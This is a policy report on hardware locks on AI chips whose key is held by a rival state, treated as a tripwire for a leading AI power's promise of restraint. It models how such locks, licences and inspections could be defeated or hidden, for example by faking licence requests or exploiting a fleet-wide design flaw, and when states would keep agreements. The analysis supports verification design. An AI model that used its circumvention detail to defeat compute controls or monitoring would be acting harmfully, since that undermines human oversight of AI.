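# Hardware locks as tripwires: can a breakable lock on a leading state's AI chips restrain it?

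## What a breakable chip lock is meant to do

A chip lock is a mechanism on or around an AI chip that stops or limits the chip's work unless some condition is met, usually that the chip has a valid licence. AI chips are specialised processors that companies and governments install by the thousand in data centres to train and run large AI systems. Because the most capable systems need so many chips, whoever controls the chips has some control over the AI. Much of the engineering work on chip locks has been meant for export control, so that a seller can ship chips abroad and still disable them if smugglers divert them.

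A less familiar proposal reverses this arrangement. A state that leads in AI would lock its own chips and let a rival hold the key, as a promise not to use its lead against that rival. This foreign-held key is cryptographic, a secret number that its holder uses to sign messages, and the locked chips need that signature to keep running. But the leader still has the chips, and with enough time and effort it could probably break the locks.

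### Why a promise is not enough

Rivals of a leading AI state have reason to fear what it will do later, whatever it intends now. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States, the most likely leader, might reassure its adversaries. They note that a small lead in AI could compound into a much larger one, and that foreign governments might contemplate war to prevent this even while nobody knows whether AI can deliver such dominance. The United States could promise to leave its rivals alone, but that promise would face a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break its word and cannot bind itself now.

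The standard account comes from the political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, and one of its examples is Europe before 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Even if Russia never attacked, a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans, and Austria-Hungary, whose internal stability was at stake there, would have to give way. Russia might have liked to promise moderation in return for not being attacked. Fearon thinks such a deal was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing, since a stronger Russia would have been drawn to press its advantage regardless of its original motives. (Fearon does not claim that this fear caused the war by itself, only that it made Berlin much more willing to risk one.)

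In Fearon's model two states divide something of value in every period. The rising state, A, would win a war today with probability p₁, and from the next period onward with a higher probability p₂. War costs the other state, B, an amount c, and both states discount each later period by a factor δ between 0 and 1. B does better by attacking at once whenever

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

or, roughly, whenever its coming loss of strength is large compared with what a war would cost it. Some invented numbers show how this works. Let A's chance of winning rise from 0.5 to 0.7, let δ be 0.9, and let war cost B twice the value of one period's whole prize. Fighting now is then worth 3 to B. If B waits, A will take nine-tenths of the prize in every later period, so that even if A hands over the entire prize today, B's total comes to only 1.9. A permanent 60–40 split in A's favour would be worth 4 to B and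 would leave both states better off than war. Nobody can hold A to it.

The risk of war here comes from a shift in power, even though neither state has misjudged the other or wants war for its own sake. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and wars over strategically valuable territory to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. Rivals fear that AI will cause such a shift.

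In Fearon's model, a rising state can also gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength if it can do so reliably, because it may then escape attack. A state that hands a rival the keys to its AI chips is attempting this, and its success depends on how reliable the limit is.

In this literature, a state ties its own hands when it acts now to increase the penalty it would suffer for breaking a promise later. It suffers no penalty if it keeps the promise. Patell and Guest contrast this with spending money up front as a sign of good faith, which proves little because a state that secretly meant to dominate its rivals would also gladly spend it to be left in peace until it was strong enough. The expense of fitting the locks should therefore not reassure anyone much. Patell and Guest also describe a stronger step than ordinary hand-tying, a "foreclosure guarantee", after which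 the state would find it extremely difficult or impossible to crush its adversaries. An unbreakable lock on every relevant chip might come close to that, but a breakable one can only increase the penalty for breaking the promise, which raises the question of where that penalty would come from.

### The licence and the key

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a typical mechanism. A locking circuit on the chip generates a long, single-use random number, which the chip's owner sends to the key-holder. If the key-holder is willing to let the chip keep working, it signs the number with its secret key to create a licence. The owner returns the licence to the chip over a network or, if necessary, on a storage device carried by hand. The locking circuit checks the signature and, if it is genuine, adds a fixed amount to a stored allowance. Each operation the circuit authorises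 uses one unit, and the chip stops when the allowance reaches zero. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip powers on, so each restart requires a new licence.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The signature prevents forgery because the chip contains only a public key, which can check signatures but not produce them. Even an owner who takes the chip apart and reads every circuit will not find a key for signing new licences. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares such licences to temporary passwords, each good for a set amount of computing, and allows for a milder version in which the chip slows down at expiry instead of stopping.

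This is a dead man's switch, because the rival stops the chip by no longer signing licences instead of by sending a stop order. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains that the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a stop order, but blocking messages can't produce a missing signature. The paper proposes the flexHEG, which seals the AI chip in an enclosure with a processor that enforces rules, and which can require licences signed by several governments. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* discusses a proposed two-country agreement under which American chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States.

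Such an arrangement exposes the leader to danger. A rival could withhold signatures out of malice, and if every copy of the key were destroyed, the chips would stop for good. Petrie's remedies include backup copies of the keys in several places and licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not halt a data centre. A cautious leader might understandably also want a private way round the lock for emergencies, but to the rival this would look the same as preparation for a breach.

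### Why the owner can probably get round it

A leading state that holds the chips has most of what an attacker needs. It can open them in its own laboratories, ruin many while its engineers learn, and keep trying without interruption. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that commercial versions of the relevant security features are typically not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Petrie's main concern is a private project that unlocks chips in secret on a budget of around a billion dollars. A state that openly unlocks chips in its possession is the harder case, which Petrie calls the "ambitious" threat model. Such a state may have helped design or manufacture the chips, and may know of weaknesses in the cryptography that others have not found. A lock with a foreign-held key would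 ordinarily face this kind of attacker.

However, breaking the lock on one chip is easier than breaking the locks on a whole fleet. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simpler lock that would run in firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, and accepts that physical attacks could defeat it. Those attacks might still need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This is the main reason to think that a breakable lock would at least take time to break. But a thief who obtained the signing key could license every chip that relied on it, without attacking the chips one by one. And as Petrie and colleagues concede, a state that makes its own chips can go back to producing them without locks, though only gradually.

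A lock is tamper-proof if interference with it fails, though in practice this is always a matter of degree. It is tamper-evident if interference leaves a trace, whether or not the interference succeeds. CNAS considers tamper-evidence the more feasible next step for AI chips, and thinks it may be enough where inspectors can examine the hardware periodically. Fuller tamper-proofing would reduce the need for inspections. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of work. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argue in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* that the hardware should prevent violations, not just deter them, because AI could do catastrophic harm before any penalty took hold.

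The distinction matters because a leading state could break its commitment covertly or overtly. In covert defection, it breaks the commitment while appearing to keep it. For example, it might disable the locks but keep requesting licences, so that the key-holder sees only routine traffic. In overt defection, others can see the breach and attribute it to the state responsible. A tamper-evident lock works only against covert defection, and only if someone on the other side can see the signs of tampering, which they can't if the chips are in a building closed to foreigners.

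### The tripwire argument

Even if the lock cannot stop the leading state, it may still serve as a tripwire. A tripwire is too weak to prevent a breach, but crossing it is meant to alert others and set off their response, as an attack on a small garrison at a threatened border is supposed to do. The argument has five premises.

1. Breaking the lock is visible. The leader cannot free enough chips to matter without its rivals finding out.
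2. Breaking the lock takes time. There is an interval between the first tampering and the point at which the freed chips have put the leader beyond its rivals' reach.
3. The breach can be attributed. Rivals can tell a decision by the leader's government from a technical fault, or from the act of a company that the government did not control.
4. Rivals can respond within that time, with something that takes effect before the interval closes.
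5. The leader minds the response. It expects to lose more from what its rivals would do than it would gain from the chips.

If all five conditions hold, the leader does best not to break the lock, even though it could. The argument depends on all five. The first four give the rivals a warning they can use, and the fifth gives the leader a reason to care that the rivals have it.

The foreign-held key provides only part of the response that the fourth premise requires. Withholding the signature does nothing to a chip whose lock the leader has already disabled. It still halts chips with intact locks, which helps a good deal early in a slow breach but not once the leader has disabled every lock. After that, the rivals need some other means of responding, such as sanctions, an end to their own restraint, or an attack on the data centres, and they must be willing to use it. Forethought treats detecting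 a violation, disabling the violator's computing power and choosing to do so as separate challenges, and worries most about the choice.

The opposing view is that a leader far enough ahead would break the locks openly and accept the consequences, because its rivals could no longer do much to hurt it. Patell and Guest concede that a state with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so, might care little what other countries thought of its broken promise.

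### Counting the warning

To compare chip locks with older cases in which one side could overcome a seal, a code or a garrison, it helps to put the warning into a single sum. The bookkeeping is this report's own:

usable warning = T − (D + A + R)

T is the time from the first tampering until a response no longer matters. D is the time rivals take to detect the tampering, A is the time they take to attribute it and decide what to do, and R is the time their response needs to take effect. If T is greater than D + A + R, the response takes effect with time to spare. Otherwise, the rivals learn of the breach but can do nothing useful about it.

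T is close to what arms-control specialists call breakout time, which is how long a state needs, after breaking its limits, to reach the capability the limits were meant to prevent. The two can differ because a response may stop mattering before the leader has the capability, for instance once it has copied its AI systems to a place its rivals cannot reach. T is also harder to estimate for AI than for nuclear weapons. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that nuclear inspectors can work out a breakout time from a country's uranium stocks and enrichment plants and use it to decide how often to visit, while nobody has a comparably mature way of predicting advances in AI.

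Suppose, again with invented figures, that T is 60 days, that monthly inspections reveal the tampering after 30 days, and that governments need another 14 to agree on who did it and what to do. If they respond with sanctions that take 90 days to hurt, the usable warning is minus 74 days. If the rivals instead stop signing licences, and the remaining ones run out within three days, the usable warning is plus 13 days, though only for the chips that are still locked. A longer licence protects the leader's data centres against a broken connection, but it also adds to R.

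A slow breach does not guarantee a long warning, either. If the leader's engineers spend a year practising on a few chips in a closed laboratory, that year adds equally to T and D, so it does not lengthen the warning. The rivals gain time only from the work still left when they find out.

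## A chip off-switch and the traces left by breaking it

The design of the lock largely determines how much work the leader still has to do when its rivals find out. The quickest lock to deploy is a single check in the chip's firmware, which relies on security hardware that AI chips already contain. But an attacker has to defeat only one lock per chip. Petrie, who proposed the firmware lock, designed the 2025 embedded off-switch to remove that weakness by putting thousands of separate locks on every chip.

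### Thousands of locks on one chip

Each lock, which Petrie calls a security block, is a small circuit that generates its own random number, checks its own licence and counts down its own allowance. It also performs some minor task that the chip cannot do without, such as addition, or sending data down one path and not another. When the allowance reaches zero the block stops performing that task, and the errors spoil the whole computation. An attacker therefore has to get past the blocks while leaving the ordinary circuits around them intact. In computer security the defender usually has to succeed every time and the attacker only once, and Petrie argues that here it is the other way round. (The paper isn't quite consistent about this. In one place the attacker has to get past every block, in another only most of them.)

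The blocks take up little room. Each needs about 9,000 logic gates to check signatures and has roughly 40,000 transistors in total. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would occupy about half of one per cent of it. But the blocks complicate the chip's layout, and a fault in them could stop a chip that has a valid licence. The random numbers also come to about 10 kilobytes of output, which Petrie notes may worry operators who keep their data centres off outside networks for fear of leaks. If a rival government held the key, these operators would have more reason to worry, because the numbers would go to that government and are hard to tell from encrypted secrets.

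The number of blocks matters because the risk of ruining the chip adds up with each one the attacker alters. Suppose, for illustration, that each block has to be altered physically and that each alteration has a one-in-1,000 chance of ruining the chip. With a single lock, 999 chips in 1,000 survive. With 10,000 blocks, the surviving share is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about five chips in 100,000. But if the attacker's engineers cut the risk per alteration to one in 100,000, about 90 per cent of the chips survive. A state with good laboratories and plenty of chips to practise on would work on lowering that risk.

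### How long the work would take

Here is an illustrative sum for a whole fleet. A leading state has 100,000 locked chips, unlocking one takes two hours of skilled work, and 500 technicians are at their benches at any moment. The job comes to 200,000 hours, or 400 hours per bench, which is about 17 days round the clock. (Keeping 500 benches busy day and night would take at least 1,500 people in three shifts. If 500 is the whole workforce and each person works eight hours a day, the job takes 50 days.)

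The leader unlocks the chips gradually, so it can benefit before the 17 days are up. After 40 hours it has 10,000 unlocked chips. Petrie's goal for the off-switch is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. If rivals also treated that number as the danger point, they would have less than two days to respond.

Two hours per chip is a guess, and for the embedded off-switch it is probably far too low. An attacker who had to deal with 10,000 blocks in two hours would have 0.72 seconds for each. At one minute per block, a single chip would take a week of continuous work, and the same 500 benches would need nearly four years for the fleet. A firmware lock has only one check to defeat on each chip and might take much less than two hours. The leader can also shorten any of these times by training more people or building machines to do the work, and it would have the money to do so.

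Some attacks take no longer on a large fleet than on a small one. One of Petrie's variants has blocks that use no cryptography and rely on a long secret shared with the key-holder. Petrie estimates that after five years of use, an attacker would need about a year to guess a valid licence for such a block. But the attacker could make guesses in every block at once, so unlocking 100,000 chips would take about as long as unlocking one.

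### One flaw that opens every chip

A flaw in the lock's design could spare the attacker nearly all of this labour. All ten thousand copies of the circuit share any mistake in it, so an error in the licence check or a weakness in the signature scheme might open every block on every chip. If the leader can exploit the flaw through software, the attack takes only as long as sending an update round a data centre, instead of 17 days. A stolen signing key or a manufacturer's back door would have the same effect.

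Petrie proposes guarding against design flaws by varying the design of the blocks. Some would use different signature schemes, including ones meant to resist quantum computers, and others would omit the random number generator or the cryptography. If each of three designs had an independent one-in-five chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that all three were flawed would be under one per cent. But the chances would probably not be independent, since the same engineers might well produce all three designs with the same tools.

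To guard against theft of the key, Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to sign together. If a rival holds the key, the leading state is the most likely thief. The lock is then only as secure as the rival's protection of the key, and a state that leads in AI may be very good at breaking into computers.

A back door is a particular worry if the leader's own companies design the chips. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips. If one chip in 100 carried an altered circuit, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Recognising the alteration is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists matching a scanned chip layout to its design files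 among the unsolved research problems.

AI makes it more likely that somebody will find a fleet-wide flaw. As of 2026, AI models are very good at finding flaws in software, and the leading state will presumably have the best ones. The rival that holds the key would have weaker tools for checking the lock. The leader could also find a flaw by studying design files, without opening a chip or breaking a seal, and keep it secret until it wanted to use it, so the rival might get no warning.

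Defenders can also use AI models to search for flaws before anyone manufactures the chips. A circuit of 9,000 gates is far simpler than a data centre's software, and engineers might even be able to prove mathematically that its logic is correct, although the proof would not cover how the physical circuit behaves under attack. But once the chips are in use, the lock stays the same while the models improve. Petrie hardwires the public key into the circuit so that nobody can change it, which also means that nobody can repair it. Engineers can repair firmware, but anyone able to issue updates could use one to remove the lock, so the key-holder would have to approve each update. Petrie's calculations assume that a chip stays in service for five years, so a lock that went on sale in 2028 would have to withstand the AI models of 2033.

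A firmware lock seems likely to give rivals very little assurance against a leader in AI. Small, varied circuits offer more, but mainly because they may force the leader back to slow physical work.

Even if a flaw unlocked the whole fleet, T (the time until a response no longer matters) would not fall to zero, because the freed chips would still need time to do something important. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for several months. Rivals might have those months to respond, but the lock would have given them almost no extra time.

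### What rivals could see

The owner of a chip with a disabled lock might stop requesting licences, because the chip no longer needs them. This would be the easiest sign of a breach to detect, and the key-holder would notice it within one licence period. However, a leader that wanted to hide the breach would keep sending requests, and in Petrie's main design the key-holder could not tell the difference. The chip holds no secret of its own, so it cannot prove that a request came from it, and any computer can produce random numbers. Petrie suggests, as future work, that the blocks could keep a signed log of the computations they authorise, which would require them to hold secrets for signing.

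A freed chip also behaves like a locked one as long as licences keep arriving. The leader could unlock its whole fleet and keep using the chips as agreed, and the rival might find out only when it stopped signing licences and the chips kept running. To find out sooner, the rival needs evidence from inside the data centre.

A sealed enclosure surrounds the chip or the whole server, and at least in theory nobody can open and close it again without leaving a mark. On a simple seal, the mark stays until an inspector checks it. More elaborate enclosures have sensors that detect an intrusion and erase secrets stored inside, so the next remote check fails. Some broken seals will have innocent explanations, because data-centre staff replace failed parts all the time. A state with good workshops may also be able to copy a seal, and an attack through software leaves the seal intact. Baker and colleagues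 list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers still have to design and manufacture.

Cameras would have a good chance of catching hundreds of people at work on opened servers, but could easily miss a few whose work looked like routine repair. The leader would also have to let its rival's cameras transmit from some of its most sensitive buildings. Cutting the feed would itself be a warning, though for the first few hours it might look like a power failure.

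Remote attestation lets a distant computer check which software a chip is running. When the chip starts up, it computes a short fingerprint of its firmware. It then uses its own secret key to sign the fingerprint together with a fresh number from the distant computer. If someone has altered the firmware, the fingerprint no longer matches the expected one. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes a similar commercial tool, a free NVIDIA service that monitors GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, and verifies their integrity cryptographically. Attestation is good at exposing altered firmware, but the fingerprint does not cover the chip's circuits. An attacker who extracts the secret key can also have another machine answer in the chip's place.

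Power meters offer a cruder check. Baker and colleagues describe using them to estimate how much computing a data centre does and comparing the total with what its owner has declared. This would expose a leading state that ran its chips beyond their licences, but not one that had unlocked them and had not yet exceeded the licences.

Inspectors can combine several of these methods, but the value of their visits depends on timing. If they come on the first of every month, a leader that starts its 17-day job on the second will finish almost two weeks before they return and find the broken seals. Surprise visits work better, but with a one-in-30 chance of a visit on any given day, the leader still has a 56 per cent chance of finishing before anyone comes. Cutting that to about 10 per cent would require surprise visits every eight days on average.

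Inspectors could also test the locks directly by trying to run chips without a licence. If the leader had broken the locks on 10,000 of its 100,000 chips, a random sample of 44 would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The test works best against physical alterations, which are hard to undo. A leader that had broken the locks through software might restore them before the inspectors arrived. None of these methods covers data centres that the leader has not declared, or chips that never had a lock.

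### Whom to blame

A broken seal in a declared data centre is fairly good evidence against the government, which knows the site and either runs it or regulates the company that does. The government could still blame a careless repair crew or a disobedient contractor, which might be believable for a dozen servers but hardly for thousands. Unlocking a fleet chip by chip would also involve many people. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the few kinds of verification that are ready to use, and think their success depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A violation with 1,500 accomplices is hard to keep secret, but exploiting a software flaw might take only a handful.

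If the leader reports chips as lost, its rivals have much less evidence, since they have no seal to examine and the report may be true. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers are taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Theft, fire and scrapping failed hardware also remove chips from the inventory. If about one per cent of a fleet of 100,000 normally disappeared in a year, the leader could probably hide a few hundred chips among the usual losses. Few would believe a claim to have lost 10,000, which is ten times the normal number.

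An agreement could reduce the time governments spend arguing about blame by requiring the owner to hand over the remains of every dead chip, and by counting missing chips above a certain number as a breach, whatever the cause. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that a state's refusal to cooperate with verification may give others grounds to presume a real violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement can also make the refusal itself a violation. These terms would make the leader responsible for losses it did not intend, so it might reject them unless they included a generous allowance for accidents.

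### How far away the hardware is

Experts who have studied the hardware closely do not think it is ready to withstand a state. Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts, and concluded in 2025 that states could probably circumvent both the security features built into chips and the monitoring devices attached to them. They thought this would remain true until research made substantial progress, but gave no date for that. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which grew out of a workshop in August 2024, likewise treats protection against tampering by state-level attackers as an open problem.

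In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security estimated that securing the hardware would take 18 months to four years. If leading firms had started work at once, the four years would end in January 2028, and the chips would then still have to reach data centres. Petrie expects new hardware to take years to design and manufacture, and longer still to replace what is already in use. One of Petrie's sources estimates that the total computing power of NVIDIA chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, 20 months after every new chip began to carry a lock, the older chips would still provide a quarter of the total if nobody had retired them.

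AI may speed up the design work and the search for flaws. It will probably help less with shortening chip production or persuading a rival that has to examine the chips for itself.

### The tracking rules of late 2026

The measures closest to adoption in the United States would track chips, not lock them. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to detect the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Within a year of the Act becoming law, those chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that helps to verify whether they have been diverted. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who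 disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that a company with notice of an inspection could move the evidence beforehand.

As of 4 December 2026 the Act was not yet law. Congressional leaders had moved in July to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave what Faisal describes as the last approval the plan needed, but the text of the defence bill had not yet been released. An advocate of AI security legislation told Marketplace that the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing was up to 65 per cent (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

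The industry has disagreed about whether tracking is practical. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Act, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the requirements "potentially infeasible".

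NVIDIA then announced on 30 November that it would require Fleet Intelligence for non-US "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI computing power. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits, and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from the research centre CSET cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country, which is what export control mainly needs, but not to show whether a chip has been moved to a laboratory across the road.

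Neither the Act nor NVIDIA's programme would give a foreign government a key or a view inside an American data centre. They might make chip identification and auditing more routine, which would help any later agreement. But they apply to exported chips, and a promise of restraint would have to cover chips in the United States.

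## An agreement built on locked chips and a model of when it holds

Petrie and colleagues proposed the flexHEG for a more ambitious purpose than tracking. Rival states would fit the hardware to their own AI chips and use it to make promises to each other. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe several such agreements and build a small mathematical model of when a state would keep one. They mainly consider rules for safe AI development that would bind every participant, rather than a promise of restraint by one leading state, but the model applies to any promise that a state might gain by breaking.

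### Monitoring, rules and vetoes

In a verification-only agreement, each state fits flexHEGs to a large share of its data-centre chips and uses them to prove that it respects agreed limits, for example on the size of training runs. The processor inside each enclosure records what the AI chip computes and signs a summary, so a state can prove that a total stayed below the limit without revealing anything else. The hardware doesn't stop violations, but a state that breaks the limits or stops sending proofs can expect the others to drop their own limits.

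In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips enforce the limits. A chip might block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model passes safety tests. The rules would have to change as AI changes, and the chips would accept a new version only if all the participants, or a large majority, had signed it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes this a requirement for the processor. It keeps the processor separate from the enclosure, partly so that different parties can build them. Because no participant can rewrite the rules alone, none can leave the agreement overnight.

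Each version of the rules would also expire, perhaps after a month at first, so that nobody could stay on an old one. A chip without a current version locks down, so any state whose signature is required can stop everybody's chips by refusing to sign the next version. Aarne and Petrie consider letting some of the signatories extend the old version. But if one signature is enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the looser ones for some of its own data centres. If the agreement has three members and an extension takes two signatures, any two of them can threaten to let the third's chips lock unless it meets their demands.

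States might instead decide they want the veto, which would let each bloc disable much of the others' AI computing by withholding operating licences. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use this power often, but it would give a lagging state leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. They call it a less explosive variant of "mutual assured AI malfunction", a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which states deter each other from bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

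A foreign-held key is a one-sided version of this veto, and it works only if the chips cannot run without the rival's signature. Aarne and Petrie also describe licences that any one of several governments can issue, so that the chips stop only if all of them refuse. That would protect the chips' owner from a spiteful key-holder, but if the leading state were one of those governments, it could license its own chips.

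### Commitments that expire

Petrie and colleagues describe a middle course called a binding commitment. A state chooses a set of rules and sets its chips to obey them for a fixed period, during which even that state cannot revoke them. The flexHEGs let others verify that the commitment is in place. Two rivals could exchange such commitments without creating a body to write rules for both. They could take turns binding a few chips at a time, so that neither has to bind all its chips before the other has bound any.

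To avoid a gap between commitments, each state also promises to renew its commitment some time before the current one expires. If it misses the renewal date, its rivals find out while its chips are still bound.

Suppose a leader has to renew its commitment 60 days before expiry and misses the date. The locks hold its chips to the old rules for another 60 days, and the leader then needs 30 days of unrestricted work to get beyond its rivals' reach. Counting from the missed date, T is 90 days, and D is zero because the rivals notice at once. If they take 14 days to decide on a response that needs 30 days to work, they have 46 days of usable warning. But this assumes the leader waits for the commitment to expire. If it can break the locks in 17 days, T falls to 47 days and the usable warning to three. A leader that wanted surprise would keep renewing on time while it prepared to break the locks,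 so the renewal date gives rivals reliable warning only if the leader leaves by the rules.

### The condition for keeping the agreement

In Aarne and Petrie's model, two states or blocs already have an agreement, and each must choose whether to keep it or cheat. If either side detects the other cheating, it abandons the limits too, and an open race follows. The model has four terms.

- U(C) is the value to a state of the agreement continuing, with the balance of power roughly as it is now. Aarne and Petrie set this to 1, and measure everything else against it.
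- U(W) is the value of winning the race, which means gaining a decisive technological advantage without a catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the probability that an open race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI systems.
- P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins the race, given that it was the first to defect and that no catastrophe occurs.

Losing the race counts as zero, and so does a catastrophe. A cheat therefore gains something only if the race avoids catastrophe, with probability 1 − P(doom), and the cheat then wins it, with probability P(W|D). Keeping the agreement is worth 1, so a state keeps it when

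U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1. Cheating is then worth 1.35 × P(W|D), which is below 1 as long as P(W|D) is below 0.74. If two evenly matched states detect each other's cheating immediately, P(W|D) is about 0.5 and cheating is worth 0.675. Aarne and Petrie think monitoring could plausibly be fast enough that a cheater would be very unlikely to have a 74 per cent chance of winning.

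The paper's values are rough. If states valued territory and resources in proportion to the amount, U(W) would be between 2 and 10, and if they cared little about gaining more, it would be close to 1. The paper uses 1.5 as a compromise. For P(doom), it starts from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 per cent. It doubles this on the grounds that an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous than the average future and that lesser catastrophes also count.

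The table applies the same inequality to other values. Each entry is the chance of winning above which a state would cheat.

| Value of winning, U(W) | P(doom) = 0.05 | P(doom) = 0.10 | P(doom) = 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

When the entry is below 0.5, even a state level with its rival and certain to be detected immediately would do better by cheating. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their result is very sensitive to U(W). If states value winning three times as much as the agreement, instead of one and a half times as much, the agreement fails at every level of risk in the table.

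Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two identical countries in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They similarly conclude that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived downsides of racing outweigh the advantage of being first, though the countries may still race.

Aarne and Petrie also print a shortcut that does not follow from their own inequality. According to the shortcut, the agreement is stable whatever the cheat's chance of winning, provided that P(doom) is above 1/U(W). But the hardest case is a cheat that is certain to win, with P(W|D) equal to 1. The inequality then becomes U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, so the correct condition is

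P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W)

The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2. When U(W) is 1.5, the shortcut requires a P(doom) of 0.67, although 0.33 is enough. Above 2, the error is more serious because it makes unstable agreements look safe. If U(W) is 4 and P(doom) is 0.3, the agreement satisfies the shortcut, but an evenly matched state would expect 4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.4 from cheating. The error doesn't affect the threshold of 0.74, because that comes from the inequality itself.

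*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches the same corrected condition with a separate model. The model assumes that a state that builds superintelligence while its rival refrains is certain to be first. Mutual restraint is then stable if P(doom) is above the gain from winning divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, any P(doom) above 10 per cent is enough. In Aarne and Petrie's units, the gain is U(W) − 1 and the loss is 1, so the threshold is again 1 − 1/U(W).

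### A leader that would win anyway

Fast detection keeps P(W|D) near 0.5 only if the two states started out evenly matched. A dominant leader might have a P(W|D) of 0.95 because it is so far ahead. With the other values unchanged, breaking the agreement is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 1.28 to this leader, so it defects even if its rivals see the breach at once. It would keep the agreement only if P(doom) were above 1 − 1/(1.5 × 0.95), or about 0.30. The value of winning may also be higher than 1.5 if the prize is lasting dominance over every rival. If it were 2, the leader would keep the agreement only if P(doom) were above 0.47.

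The rival can expect only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 0.07, from the race that follows, compared with 1 under the agreement, so it has good reason to respond drastically. But detection matters to the leader only if the response hurts it. In the model, the response would have to lower the leader's chance of winning from 0.95 to below 0.74. Alternatively, it could impose a penalty that the leader would suffer even if it won. The model has no term for such a penalty, but subtracting one from the leader's expected value shows that it would have to exceed 0.28, over a quarter of what the agreement is worth to the leader.

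Patell and Guest suggest a possible penalty: the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. An aggressive leading state might try to recover them by force, but it would have to do so while attacking its rival, which is harder than attacking the rival alone. They doubt that any politically acceptable penalty could outweigh the gains from dominance.

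Another option is to make the agreement more attractive. Aarne and Petrie apply the same model to the decision to join, and think a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning might sign. With their example values it would not, because racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, compared with 1 for the agreement. It would sign if P(doom) were above about 0.17, or if the laggard offered concessions that raised the value of the agreement to the leader by more than 8 per cent. For the leader with a 95 per cent chance, the concessions would have to raise that value by more than 28 per cent.

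Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach almost the opposite conclusion about which side is tempted. In their model two unequal states choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing, and a catastrophe can be much worse than losing. A state whose rival is pausing will pause too if

C ≥ (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × q − 1

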